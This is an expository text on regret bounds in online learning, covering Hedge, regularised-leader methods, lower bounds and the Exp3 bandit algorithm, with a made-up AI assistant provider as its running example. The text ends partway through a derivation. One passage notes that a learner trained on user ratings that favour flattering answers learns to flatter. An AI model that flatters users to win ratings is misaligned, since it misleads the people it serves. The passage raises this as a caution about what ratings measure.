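# Regret bounds for online learning when feedback is changing, falsified or strategic

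## Learning from a stream of feedback, and what regret measures

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies a learner who repeatedly acts, receives feedback and adjusts. The name comes from online algorithms in computer science, which must commit to decisions before seeing all of their input, and has nothing to do with the internet. Statistical learning, the more familiar approach, separates training from testing and treats the data as independent draws from one fixed distribution. In online learning, the learner predicts and updates in the same stream, and the theory makes no assumption about where the data come from. The source may be a stable population, a population whose tastes are changing, or someone who wants the learner to fail.

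Under assumptions this weak, nobody can promise that the learner will do well in absolute terms, since the data may be too hard for any learner. Theorists instead prove a regret bound, a limit on how much worse the learner does in total than a benchmark picked in hindsight. Proofs matter more here than in most of machine learning, because good results on a fixed dataset are little evidence that a method will do well on a sequence someone designed to cause trouble. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, gives the example of Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, which turned out to fail on particular sequences of losses.

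### The repeated game

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, set up the game in a form that is still standard. There are N options and T rounds. In round t:

1. The learner picks a probability distribution $p_t$ over the options.
2. The environment gives each option i a loss $\ell_t(i)$, a number between 0 and 1 that says how badly the option did. (Reward is the opposite, one minus the loss.)
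3. The learner pays the average loss under its distribution, $\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)$.
4. The learner sees some or all of the losses and updates.

The running example is a provider of an AI assistant that can answer users in any of N styles. Each round, the provider decides how often to use each style, collects ratings, and changes the proportions. The provider and all its numbers are made up.

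The game has two restrictions. First, losses must stay within known limits. Hazan (2019) points out in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* that an adversary without such limits could shrink the scale of the losses every round, so that the learner never made up for its first mistake. Second, the classical model is what *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls stateless, meaning that an action affects only the current round's payoff. This is a strong assumption for an assistant, because users who get chatty answers for a month may come to want them or hate them.

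The regret after T rounds is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)\;-\;\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i),$$

which is what the learner paid minus what the best single option would have cost over the same rounds. The full name is external regret. The thing on the right of the minus sign, against which one measures, is the comparator.

Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. If regret grows like √T, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and about 1,000 after a million rounds (0.001 per round). If it grows like T/10, the learner loses an average of 0.1 per round to the best fixed option, however long it plays.

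Orabona uses statistics to motivate comparing the learner with a single fixed option. When the data are independent draws from one distribution, the best strategy is a single prediction, which makes it the natural benchmark. He then keeps this benchmark without assuming a distribution, though he concedes that it is no longer obviously the right one for arbitrary sequences. No learner can be sure of matching the most demanding benchmark, which picks the best option in every round. If a fair coin decides each round which of two styles has loss 0 and which has loss 1, every learner has an expected loss of T/2 over T rounds, while picking the best style in every round gives a loss of 0. Benchmarks that may change, but only to a limited extent, lie between these two and lead to dynamic regret.

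### Five rounds by hand

Suppose the provider has three styles: brief, detailed and friendly. It starts by giving each the same probability. In each later round, it gives probability 0.8 to the style that had the lowest loss in the previous round and 0.1 to each of the others. In the table below, users want short answers for the first two rounds and long ones after that, and nobody feels strongly about the friendly style.

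| Round | Brief | Detailed | Friendly | Provider's odds | Provider's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Total | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | | 2.01 |

In round 2, for instance, the provider's loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.22. The best fixed style is the detailed one, with a total loss of 2.2. The provider's total loss is 2.01, so its regret is −0.19. Regret can be negative because the provider may switch styles but is compared with a single fixed style. Orabona's definition of a "no-regret" algorithm allows for this, since it requires average regret to end up at or below zero.

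Now shuffle the same five rounds so that tastes alternate.

| Round | Brief | Detailed | Friendly | Provider's odds | Provider's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Total | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | | 3.55 |

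The totals for the three styles have not changed, but the provider's regret is now +1.35. A provider that ignored the ratings and chose among the styles with equal odds would have had a loss of 2.5 in either order, for a regret of 0.3. So favoring last round's winner does better than equal odds when tastes are steady for a while, but much worse when they flip. A regret bound has to hold for every sequence, including these two.

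### Why the learner has to randomise

An obvious fix is to use the whole record instead of only the last round. Follow-the-leader always plays whatever would have been best so far, and in some games it works very well. In Orabona's opening example, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1 each round, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared error. Follow-the-leader guesses the average of the numbers so far. If it could include the current number in that average before guessing, it would do at least as well as the best single guess in hindsight. The actual guess leaves that number out, but one new number moves an average of t numbers by at most 1/t, and these differences add up to roughly ln T over T rounds. Orabona bounds the regret by 4 + 4 ln T for any sequence, which is about 41 after 10,000 rounds.

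Picking a style is harder because the learner can't serve an average of two styles. When two styles are nearly tied, a single round of ratings can switch the leader from one to the other.

Hazan shows that an adversary can force linear regret on any deterministic rule, not only follow-the-leader. Suppose the provider uses such a rule to choose one of two styles each round. An adversary who knows the rule can predict each choice, give that style loss 1, and give the other loss 0. After T rounds the provider's total loss is T. Exactly one style has loss 1 in each round, so the two styles' total losses also add up to T, and the better style's total is at most T/2. The provider's regret is therefore at least T/2. The adversary can write out the whole sequence of losses beforehand by simulating the rule, without observing the provider's choices.

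Randomising removes this advantage, provided the adversary must set the losses before the learner draws its action. Freund and Schapire let the losses depend on the learner's current distribution, so the adversary may know the probability of each action. A provider with many users can get much the same protection without randomising, by giving each style to a share of them and incurring the average loss.

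Coin-tossing alone achieves little, though. If the brief style has loss 0 in every round and the detailed style has loss 1, a provider that sticks to even odds has an expected loss of T/2 over T rounds, while the comparator loses nothing. The provider has to shift the odds towards what has worked, slowly enough that no single round changes them much. Exponential weights are the standard way to do this. Hazan quantifies the gain in a game where each expert's advice is right or wrong. If the best of N experts makes L mistakes, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than 2L, while a randomised one can keep its expected mistakes to (1 + ε)L + (ln N)/ε for any ε between 0 and ½. With ten experts, L = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the randomised bound is about 1,096 mistakes, compared with 2,000 for a deterministic algorithm.

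### Where the idea came from

Leonard Savage introduced regret in 1951, while reviewing a book on statistical decisions by Abraham Wald. According to Orabona's history, Savage called the quantity "loss" because he found the word "regret" too emotional; John Milnor seems to have suggested the current name. The statistician James Hannan applied the idea to repeated games in 1957. His strategy responds at each stage to a smoothed version of the opponent's past moves, and its average regret tends to zero. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, suggest that his cryptic style and notation may explain why so few people noticed. Computer scientists rediscovered the result in the 1990s. *Conditional Universal Consistency* credits David Blackwell (in 1956) and Hannan with the first rules of this kind, and adds that every such rule must randomise in at least some situations.

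Computer scientists had approached the problem through prediction. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) considers a learner with a pool of prediction algorithms, one of which is probably good, though the learner does not know which. An older scheme discarded an algorithm at its first error, so a little noise could eliminate them all. Littlestone and Warmuth instead take a weighted vote and, after a mistake, multiply the weight of each algorithm that was wrong by a constant below 1. Freund and Schapire extended this from right-or-wrong predictions to any losses between 0 and 1. They open with a gambler who splits his stake among friends and hopes to do nearly as well as if he had bet everything with the luckiest of them. They call the shortfall "net loss", which is the same as regret, and prove that it grows no faster than √(T ln N).

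### What the learner sees, and who sets the losses

That bound requires full information, meaning the learner sees the loss of every option after each round. The provider would need ratings for an answer in every style, including the styles it did not serve. Usually it has only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answer the user saw. This is called bandit feedback, after a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who sees only what the machine he played paid.

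With preference feedback, a rater sees two answers and says which is better, and the learner receives only that choice. Researchers call learning from such comparisons the dueling bandit problem. A comparison doesn't show how good either answer is, so two bad answers still produce a winner. Feedback can also be missing for some decisions but not others. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a spam filter that receives user feedback only on the emails it let through.

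"Adversary" is the usual word for whatever produces the losses, hostile or not. An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses in advance, while an adaptive adversary reacts to the learner's past choices. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives the weather as an example of an oblivious adversary and competing traders in a stock market as an example of an adaptive one.

The formula for regret is the same for both kinds of adversary, and many of the bounds hold for both, but a bound is hard to interpret when the adversary is adaptive. Suppose users see that complaints get them longer answers, and so complain more. The comparator's total for the brief style then comes from ratings that users gave in reaction to the answers the provider actually served. If it had served brief answers all along, they would have rated differently. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* concludes that external regret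 has no natural interpretation in this setting, and *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* (2014) calls it "completely inadequate" there. Both favor policy regret, which accounts for how the adversary would have reacted to the comparator.

### Language models trained on ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Usually, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score better on that prediction. This resembles the repeated game because the language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, people react to some of them, and the update makes the better-liked ones more probable. If a company keeps retraining on its users' ratings, each retraining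 is another round of the game.

A theorem about the learner in the game does not automatically hold for a large network trained with RLHF. The learner in the game adjusts a short list of N probabilities, and the only effect of raising one is to lower the others. An RLHF update changes the network's weights, which also shifts its answers to questions that nobody has rated.

### A relative measure

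Suppose every style on the provider's list produces factual errors and has an average loss of 0.9. A provider with zero regret then also averages 0.9. Littlestone and Warmuth note that their bounds are useful when the pool contains at least one member that performs well on whatever arrives. Under full information, widening the pool to make such a member more likely raises the regret bound slowly. Going from 10 options to 1,000 triples ln N, so a bound of order √(T ln N) rises by a factor of about 1.7.

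Adding styles to the list does not help when the loss measures the wrong thing. If the provider's losses are based on user ratings, and users rate flattering answers above accurate ones, then a provider with low regret has learned to flatter users about as well as the highest-rated style on its list.

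## Every option scored each round: Hedge and entropic regularisation

Suppose the provider has full information, meaning it sees a rating for every style in every round. Freund and Schapire proposed the Hedge algorithm for this case. Hedge keeps a weight for each option and shrinks it exponentially with the option's losses. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) lists "multiplicative weight update" and "weighted majority forecaster" as other names for it. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls it exponential weights and describes its small regret as "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning".

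### The update

Every option starts with weight $w_1(i)=1$. In round t, the learner does two things:

1. It plays option i with probability $p_t(i)=w_t(i)/W_t$, where $W_t=\sum_i w_t(i)$ is the total weight.
2. It sees all N losses and sets $w_{t+1}(i)=w_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)}$.

The positive number η is the learning rate. Multiplying out the updates gives $w_t(i)=e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}$, where $L_{t-1}(i)$ is the option's total loss over the first t − 1 rounds. The current odds depend only on these totals, not on the order in which the losses arrived. When η is close to zero, the odds stay nearly equal. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) point out in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* that Hedge becomes follow-the-leader as η goes to infinity. They add that if η = 1 and an expert's loss is minus the log of the probability it gave to the data, Hedge's odds are the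 Bayesian posterior over experts.

The table uses the five made-up rounds of ratings for the brief, detailed and friendly styles to show the effect of a gradual update. It gives the regret of three rules when tastes change once and when the same rounds arrive in alternating order.

| Rule | Tastes change once | Tastes alternate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on last round's winner | −0.19 | 1.35 |
| Equal odds throughout | 0.30 | 0.30 |
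| Hedge with η = 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Reordering the rounds hardly changes Hedge's regret. Equal odds do better still, but only because five rounds are too few to separate the styles.

### The proof

The proof tracks the logarithm of the total weight. Large losses for the learner make the total weight small, but the total includes every option's weight, so it can't be very small if even one option does well.

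In one round, the total weight changes by the factor

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_i\frac{w_t(i)}{W_t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)}=\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)}.$$

This is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$, where X is the loss of an option drawn with the learner's odds. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random numbers between 0 and 1, bounds the logarithm of that average:

$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}\;\le\;-\eta\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

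The 8 comes from a Taylor expansion in η. At η = 0, the logarithm is zero and its slope is minus the average loss. Its second derivative is the variance of X under reweighted probabilities, which is at most ¼ because X lies between 0 and 1. The remainder is therefore at most η²/2 × ¼ = η²/8.

Now add up the T rounds. The left side collapses to $\ln W_{T+1}-\ln W_1$, and $W_1=N$. Writing $\hat L_T$ for the learner's total loss,

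$$\ln W_{T+1}\;\le\;\ln N-\eta\hat L_T+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

For the other direction, drop every weight except that of the best option i*:

$$\ln W_{T+1}\;\ge\;\ln w_{T+1}(i^*)=-\eta L_T(i^*).$$

Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by η gives

$$R_T=\hat L_T-L_T(i^*)\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

*Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026), a paper about setting prices, uses the same argument with rewards between −1 and 1 instead of losses.

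### Choosing the learning rate

The term ln N/η is the cost of starting with no idea which option is best, and it is large when the odds move slowly. The term ηT/8 is the cost of reacting to ratings that turn out to mean nothing, and it is large when the odds move fast. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which gives

$$R_T\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln N}.$$

With N = 10 styles and T = 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. At this rate, a style with a loss of 1 loses about 4% of its weight in that round. A style whose loss is 0.1 higher per round than the best one's has 65% of the best one's weight after 100 rounds, but only 1.4% after 1,000.

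Small errors in η increase the bound only modestly. Doubling or halving η raises the bound from 107 to 134, while a tenfold error in either direction raises it to about 542.

Many textbooks give a bound twice as large. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), for instance, prove ln N/η + ηT/2, which leads to √(2T ln N), or about 215 in the example. The larger bound follows from the inequality $e^{-x}\le 1-x+x^2/2$ for x ≥ 0, which is easier to check than Hoeffding's lemma but looser.

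### Hedge as a penalised choice

Hedge also arises from an attempt to fix follow-the-leader. De Rooij and colleagues describe two experts whose losses alternate, with ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, … for one and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … for the other. After each round, the leader is the expert that will lose 1 in the next round. Over 10,000 rounds, follow-the-leader loses nearly 10,000, while each expert loses about 5,000. But the experts' totals never differ by more than ½, so there was never a good reason to prefer either one strongly.

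Follow-the-regularised-leader adds a penalty for committing. It picks the distribution

$$p_t=\arg\min_p\Big\{\sum_i p(i)\,L_{t-1}(i)+\frac1\eta\,\psi(p)\Big\},$$

where ψ is a convex function, the regulariser. Take ψ(p) = Σ p(i) ln p(i), the negative Shannon entropy. It equals −ln N at equal odds and rises to 0 when all the probability is on one option. At the minimum, raising any one probability at the expense of another must make no difference, so

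$$L_{t-1}(i)+\frac{\ln p(i)+1}{\eta}$$

has the same value for every i. Solving for p(i) makes it proportional to $e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}$, which is Hedge. On the two alternating experts, with η tuned for 10,000 rounds, Hedge never gives the leader a probability above 0.503, and its regret is about 30.

Online mirror descent reaches the same odds by another route. Instead of going back to the totals, the learner starts from its current odds and balances the newest losses against the distance it moves:

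$$p_{t+1}=\arg\min_p\Big\{\sum_i p(i)\,\ell_t(i)+\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_t)\Big\},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p(i)\ln\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}.$$

The solution multiplies each probability by $e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$ and rescales, which is again the Hedge update. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) presents learning from expert advice in this form. The KL divergence of p from q is the Bregman divergence of negative entropy ψ, which is the height of ψ at p above its tangent at q. RLHF also uses a KL penalty, to keep the updated model near the reference policy. If ψ is instead half the squared Euclidean length, the divergence becomes half the squared distance and mirror descent becomes ordinary online gradient descent.

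With negative entropy and a constant η, follow-the-regularised-leader and mirror descent make identical choices. In general they differ, because mirror descent keeps only its current point. They can differ when the set of allowed choices has a boundary or when the regulariser varies over time, though Orabona warns that even experts often think only the boundary matters. The derivation can also run the other way. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven and van Erven, 2018) starts from exponential weights and recovers online gradient descent as the case with a Gaussian prior.

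### A bound for any regulariser

The proof through the total weight works only for entropy. A more general argument covers other regularisers and shows which properties of ψ matter.

Let x be the learner's choice from a closed convex set, such as the set of distributions over N options, and write ⟨ℓ, x⟩ for Σ ℓ(i)x(i). Pick a norm ‖·‖ for measuring how far choices move. Its dual norm ‖ℓ‖₊ is the largest value that ⟨ℓ, x⟩ can take when ‖x‖ ≤ 1. Call ψ μ-strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangents by at least (μ/2) times the squared distance from the point of contact. Then follow-the-regularised-leader satisfies

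$$R_T\;\le\;\frac{\max\psi-\min\psi}{\eta}\;+\;\frac{\eta}{2\mu}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\ell_t\|_+^2 .$$

The proof has two parts. Let $F_t(x)=\psi(x)/\eta+\sum_{s<t}\langle\ell_s,x\rangle$ be the quantity that the learner minimises in round t, and $x_t$ its choice. Since $x_{T+1}$ minimises $F_{T+1}$, its value there is at most that of any fixed comparator u:

$$F_{T+1}(x_{T+1})\;\le\;\frac{\psi(u)}{\eta}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle\ell_t,u\rangle.$$

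The starting value is $F_1(x_1)=\min\psi/\eta$. Write $F_{T+1}(x_{T+1})$ as this starting value plus the changes from round to round, then rearrange:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle\ell_t,x_t-u\rangle\;\le\;\frac{\psi(u)-\min\psi}{\eta}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[F_{t+1}(x_t)-F_{t+1}(x_{t+1})\big].$$

Each bracket is what the learner would have saved by knowing $\ell_t$ before choosing, with the penalty included. It remains to show that this saving is small. Splitting off the newest loss gives

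$$F_{t+1}(x_t)-F_{t+1}(x_{t+1})=\langle\ell_t,x_t-x_{t+1}\rangle-\big[F_t(x_{t+1})-F_t(x_t)\big].$$

Write d for the distance ‖x_t − x_{t+1}‖. By the definition of the dual norm, the inner product is at most ‖ℓ_t‖₊d. Since $x_t$ minimises $F_t$, strong convexity makes the last bracket at least μd²/2η. The saving is therefore at most

$$\|\ell_t\|_+\,d-\frac{\mu}{2\eta}\,d^2\;\le\;\frac{\eta}{2\mu}\,\|\ell_t\|_+^2,$$

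because the left side is a downward parabola in d and the right side is its peak. Adding up the rounds completes the proof. For convex losses that are not linear, Orabona replaces ℓ_t with a gradient (or a subgradient, where the loss has a kink), since a convex function lies above its tangents.

Strong convexity is used only to bound the saving, by limiting how far one round of ratings can move the choice. If ψ were flat, nothing would stop the learner from jumping from one option to another, as follow-the-leader does, and the saving could stay near 1 in every round. Scaling ψ up adds curvature, which makes the choices steadier, but it also widens ψ's range, which increases the other term in the bound.

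### Entropy or Euclidean distance

Two natural regularisers for a list of probabilities are negative entropy and half the squared Euclidean length, ½Σp(i)². Both are smallest when all probabilities are equal, which is where the learner starts. Their ranges are similar in size, but they are strongly convex with respect to different norms.

| | Negative entropy | Half squared Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
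| Range over distributions | ln N | ½(1 − 1/N) |
| Norm in which μ = 1 | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean length |
| Largest possible ‖ℓ‖₊² | 1 | N |
| Best η | √(2 ln N / T) | √((1 − 1/N) / (NT)) |
| Bound | √(2T ln N) | √((N − 1)T) |
| Bound for N = 1,000, T = 10,000 | about 372 | about 3,161 |

The large difference comes from the third row. The dual of the sum of absolute values is the largest absolute entry, so a loss vector with entries between 0 and 1 has dual norm at most 1 for any number of options N, while its Euclidean length can be as large as √N. *Lecture Notes* (2019) poses the same comparison as a puzzle, in which online gradient descent has regret of order √(NT) and Hedge has regret of order √(T ln N) on the same problem.

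Upper bounds alone don't prove that one method does worse, but the Euclidean version does do worse in an easy case where one of 1,000 styles has loss 0 in every round and the other 999 have loss 1. With the learning rates in the table, Hedge gives the good style half the probability after about 186 rounds, and its total regret is also about 186. The Euclidean version takes about 1,580 rounds and has a total regret of about 1,580, because it adds at most about 0.0003 to the good style's probability each round. Hedge multiplies that probability, which starts at 0.001 and grows by about 4% a round at first, so the increases compound.

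The Euclidean version can't catch up by using a bigger η. When many styles get bad ratings at once by chance, larger additive changes across a thousand entries would add up to a large shift in the probabilities. Entropy has curvature 1/p(i) in the direction of option i, so the probabilities of unlikely options change by small amounts and those of likely options by larger amounts.

The entropic bound in the table is also twice the bound from Hoeffding's lemma. Adding the same constant to every option's loss changes neither the odds nor the regret, so we can subtract ½ from each loss and work with losses between −½ and ½. The largest squared dual norm then falls from 1 to ¼, and the general bound becomes ln N/η + ηT/8, as before. The Euclidean bound also halves, so for 1,000 styles the entropic bound is 186 and the Euclidean bound is 1,580.

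The Euclidean version has the better bound in some cases. With only two or three options, √(N − 1) is smaller than √(2 ln N). The Euclidean bound can also be better when only a few losses in a round differ from the rest. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,000 styles satisfies users in each round, though the style may change between rounds. Subtracting 1 from every loss leaves a vector with a single −1, whose Euclidean length is 1. The Euclidean bound is then about 100, compared with 186 for entropy. Ignoring constants, Orabona finds that the entropic bound lies between √(ln N/N) and √(ln N) times the Euclidean one, depending on the structure of the losses.

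The choice of regulariser also depends on the set the learner picks from. If that set is a ball instead of a set of distributions, Euclidean distance is suitable, but negative entropy isn't defined on all of it. Regularisers between these two include Tsallis entropy, which is useful with bandit feedback, and some based on other norms. Entropy is the safer choice for a provider that gets ratings between 0 and 1 for many styles and knows nothing else about them.

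### Why no learner can do much better

Suppose each style's loss in each round is decided by a separate fair coin toss. Past tosses don't help predict the next one, so every learner has an expected loss of T/2. Each style's total loss also averages T/2, with a standard deviation of √T/2. But the comparator is the best style in hindsight, and with many styles, at least one will have a total below T/2 by chance.

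With T = 10,000, each total averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. The best of ten such totals is on average about 77 below 5,000, so any learner's expected regret is about 77. At least one particular sequence of losses must then cost it that much. Hedge's bound for this case is 107. For 1,000 styles, the numbers are about 162 and 186. In general, the best of N totals falls short of the average by about

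$$\frac{\sqrt T}{2}\cdot\sqrt{2\ln N}=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln N},$$

and this approximation becomes exact, in ratio, as T and then N grow. So Hedge's bound has the right dependence on T and N, and in the limit even the right constant. De Rooij and colleagues cite a matching lower bound from a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi.

The lower bound comes from choosing the comparator in hindsight, after luck has given equally good options different total scores. It doesn't depend on a hostile opponent.

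*On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) considers options that each consist of m items chosen from d. For example, if a style is a choice of 3 traits from a list of 20, there are 1,140 styles. Under mild conditions on m, d and T, for any learning rate, some sequence of losses gives Hedge an expected regret of at least order √(Tm ln(d/m)). Since m ln(d/m) is of the same order as ln N, where N is the number of combinations, tuning the learning rate cannot improve on the order √(T ln N) in these problems.

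Worst-case bounds can be far too pessimistic when the data are easy. De Rooij and colleagues note that if one style is better on average and the ratings are independent draws, follow-the-leader has bounded regret, while the regret of Hedge tuned for the worst case typically grows as √T. Their FlipFlop algorithm alternates between follow-the-leader and a version of Hedge, and its regret is within a constant factor of the better of follow-the-leader's regret and Hedge's guarantee. For smooth convex losses, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret*, obtain bounds of order √V_T, where V_T is the sum of the squared changes in the losses' gradients between consecutive rounds. These bounds are no worse in order than √T, and much smaller when consecutive rounds are alike.

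### When nobody knows T

The best η depends on T, and a provider seldom knows how long it will run the system. The simplest remedy is the doubling trick, which runs Hedge for 1 round, then restarts it for 2 rounds, then 4, then 8 and so on, with η tuned to the length of each block. The total regret is at most the sum of the blocks' bounds, and because the lengths grow geometrically, that sum is at most about 3.4 times the bound for a known T. In the example with ten styles, the bound rises from 107 to at most 366. The trick is wasteful because each restart discards the weights built up from earlier ratings.

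Lowering η each round avoids the restarts. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) sets η_t = 2√(ln N/t), which bounds the regret by √(T ln N) for every T. In the example this bound is about 152, which is √2 times the bound for a known T.

With a changing η, the learner has to recompute its odds from the totals, as $e^{-\eta_t L_{t-1}(i)}$, instead of multiplying the current odds by a new factor, as mirror descent does. Orabona shows that the standard proof for mirror descent with a changing learning rate involves the largest possible KL divergence between two distributions, which has no upper limit. Recomputing from the totals is follow-the-regularised-leader, and its bound involves the range of the entropy, ln N, instead.

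AdaHedge, also by de Rooij and colleagues, tunes η from observed losses. The quantity −(1/η) ln(W_{t+1}/W_t), which they call the mix loss, is at most the learner's actual loss in the round, and by Hoeffding's lemma the gap between them is at most η/8. AdaHedge adds up these gaps and sets η to ln N divided by their running sum, so rounds with a small gap barely lower η. It can be run without knowing T or the range of the losses. Its regret bound is of order √(L*(T − L*) ln N / T), where L* is the best option's total loss, plus a term that doesn't grow with T. If the best style nearly always succeeds, this is far below √(T ln N).

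### Five assumptions

Hedge's guarantee rests on five assumptions. The algebra uses the first four, while the fifth concerns what the result means.

1. **Losses are bounded.** Hoeffding's lemma needs losses between 0 and 1. If they range over an interval of length B, the tuned bound grows by a factor of B. The learner need not always know the range: AdaHedge adapts to it, and Zhao, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning*, handle unlimited sets of choices without knowing the largest gradient in advance. But the size of that gradient still appears in their bounds, in one of them to the fourth power, so a single enormous loss can still do great damage.

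2. **The learner sees every option's loss.** The update multiplies every weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$, and the formula for W_{t+1}/W_t sums over all N options. A provider that has ratings only for the style it served cannot carry out this step.

3. **The loss the learner sees is the loss that matters.** The same numbers ℓ_t(i) set the weights, the learner's total and the best option's total. If some of the ratings are fake, or reward flattery over accuracy, the proof still goes through, but it then limits regret as measured by those ratings.

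4. **The benchmark is one fixed option.** The lower bound on W_{T+1} keeps a single weight, whose exponent is the total loss of one option over all T rounds. If users want brief answers for the first half and detailed ones for the second, no weight records the total loss of switching at the right moment.

5. **The losses would have been the same had the learner acted otherwise.** No step of the algebra needs this, and the inequality holds for whatever losses occurred. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* assumes an oblivious adversary, so the identity of the best action doesn't depend on what the algorithm did. With an adaptive adversary it can, which is the reason for measuring policy regret instead.

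## Only the chosen option scored: Exp3 and Tsallis-INF

Now suppose that each round is one answer to one user, and the provider gets a rating only for the style it showed. To run Hedge, the provider has to fill in the other N − 1 losses. If it enters zeros, a style's total loss will mostly reflect how often it was shown, and a mediocre style that users rarely saw will look excellent.

### Estimating losses the provider did not see

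The standard remedy is to divide the observed loss by the probability of having observed it. If $I_t$ is the style the provider draws in round t, the importance-weighted estimate is

$$\hat\ell_t(i)=\begin{cases}\ell_t(i)/p_t(i) & \text{if } I_t=i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A style with a one-in-ten chance of appearing has its rating counted ten times over when it does appear, which makes up for the nine rounds in ten when it counts as zero. The average over the draw is

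$$p_t(i)\cdot\frac{\ell_t(i)}{p_t(i)}+\big(1-p_t(i)\big)\cdot 0=\ell_t(i),$$

so the estimate is unbiased for every style that has some chance of appearing. The calculation needs no assumption about where the losses come from. It does need the provider to choose at random, to know the odds it used and to keep every rating. A provider that throws away some of the bad ratings will underestimate the losses.

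The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Its variance is $\ell_t(i)^2\,(1/p_t(i)-1)$, which grows without limit as the probability $p_t(i)$ shrinks. The table shows a style with a true loss of 0.5 in every round.

| Chance of showing the style | Estimate when shown | Standard deviation, one round | Standard deviation of the average over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
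| 0.1 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 5.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 15.8 | 0.16 |

In the last row, users see the style only about ten times in 10,000 rounds, so the provider could easily estimate the style's average loss as 0.35 or 0.65.

### The Exp3 bound

Exp3 ("exponential weights for exploration and exploitation") is Hedge run on these estimates. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire introduced it in 2002 with some uniform random exploration mixed in. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) analyses a version without the mixing, which turned out to be unnecessary.

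The argument through the total weight still works, except for Hoeffding's lemma, because the estimates can be far larger than 1. But they are never negative, so the inequality $e^{-x}\le 1-x+x^2/2$ applies, and it gives a second-order bound for any fixed style k:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_i p_t(i)\,\hat\ell_t(i)-\sum_t\hat\ell_t(k)\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_t\sum_i p_t(i)\,\hat\ell_t(i)^2 .$$

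Now average over the provider's draws:

- The sum $\sum_i p_t(i)\hat\ell_t(i)$ has one nonzero term, which equals $\ell_t(I_t)$, the loss the provider actually incurred.
- The estimate $\hat\ell_t(k)$ averages to the true loss $\ell_t(k)$.
- The term $p_t(i)\,\hat\ell_t(i)^2$ averages to $p_t(i)\cdot p_t(i)\cdot\ell_t(i)^2/p_t(i)^2=\ell_t(i)^2$, which is at most 1. Over N styles, the sum is at most N.

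The last step is what rescues the algorithm. A rarely shown style has a wildly variable estimate, but the bound multiplies the squared estimate by the same small probability, and the two effects cancel. The expected regret is therefore at most

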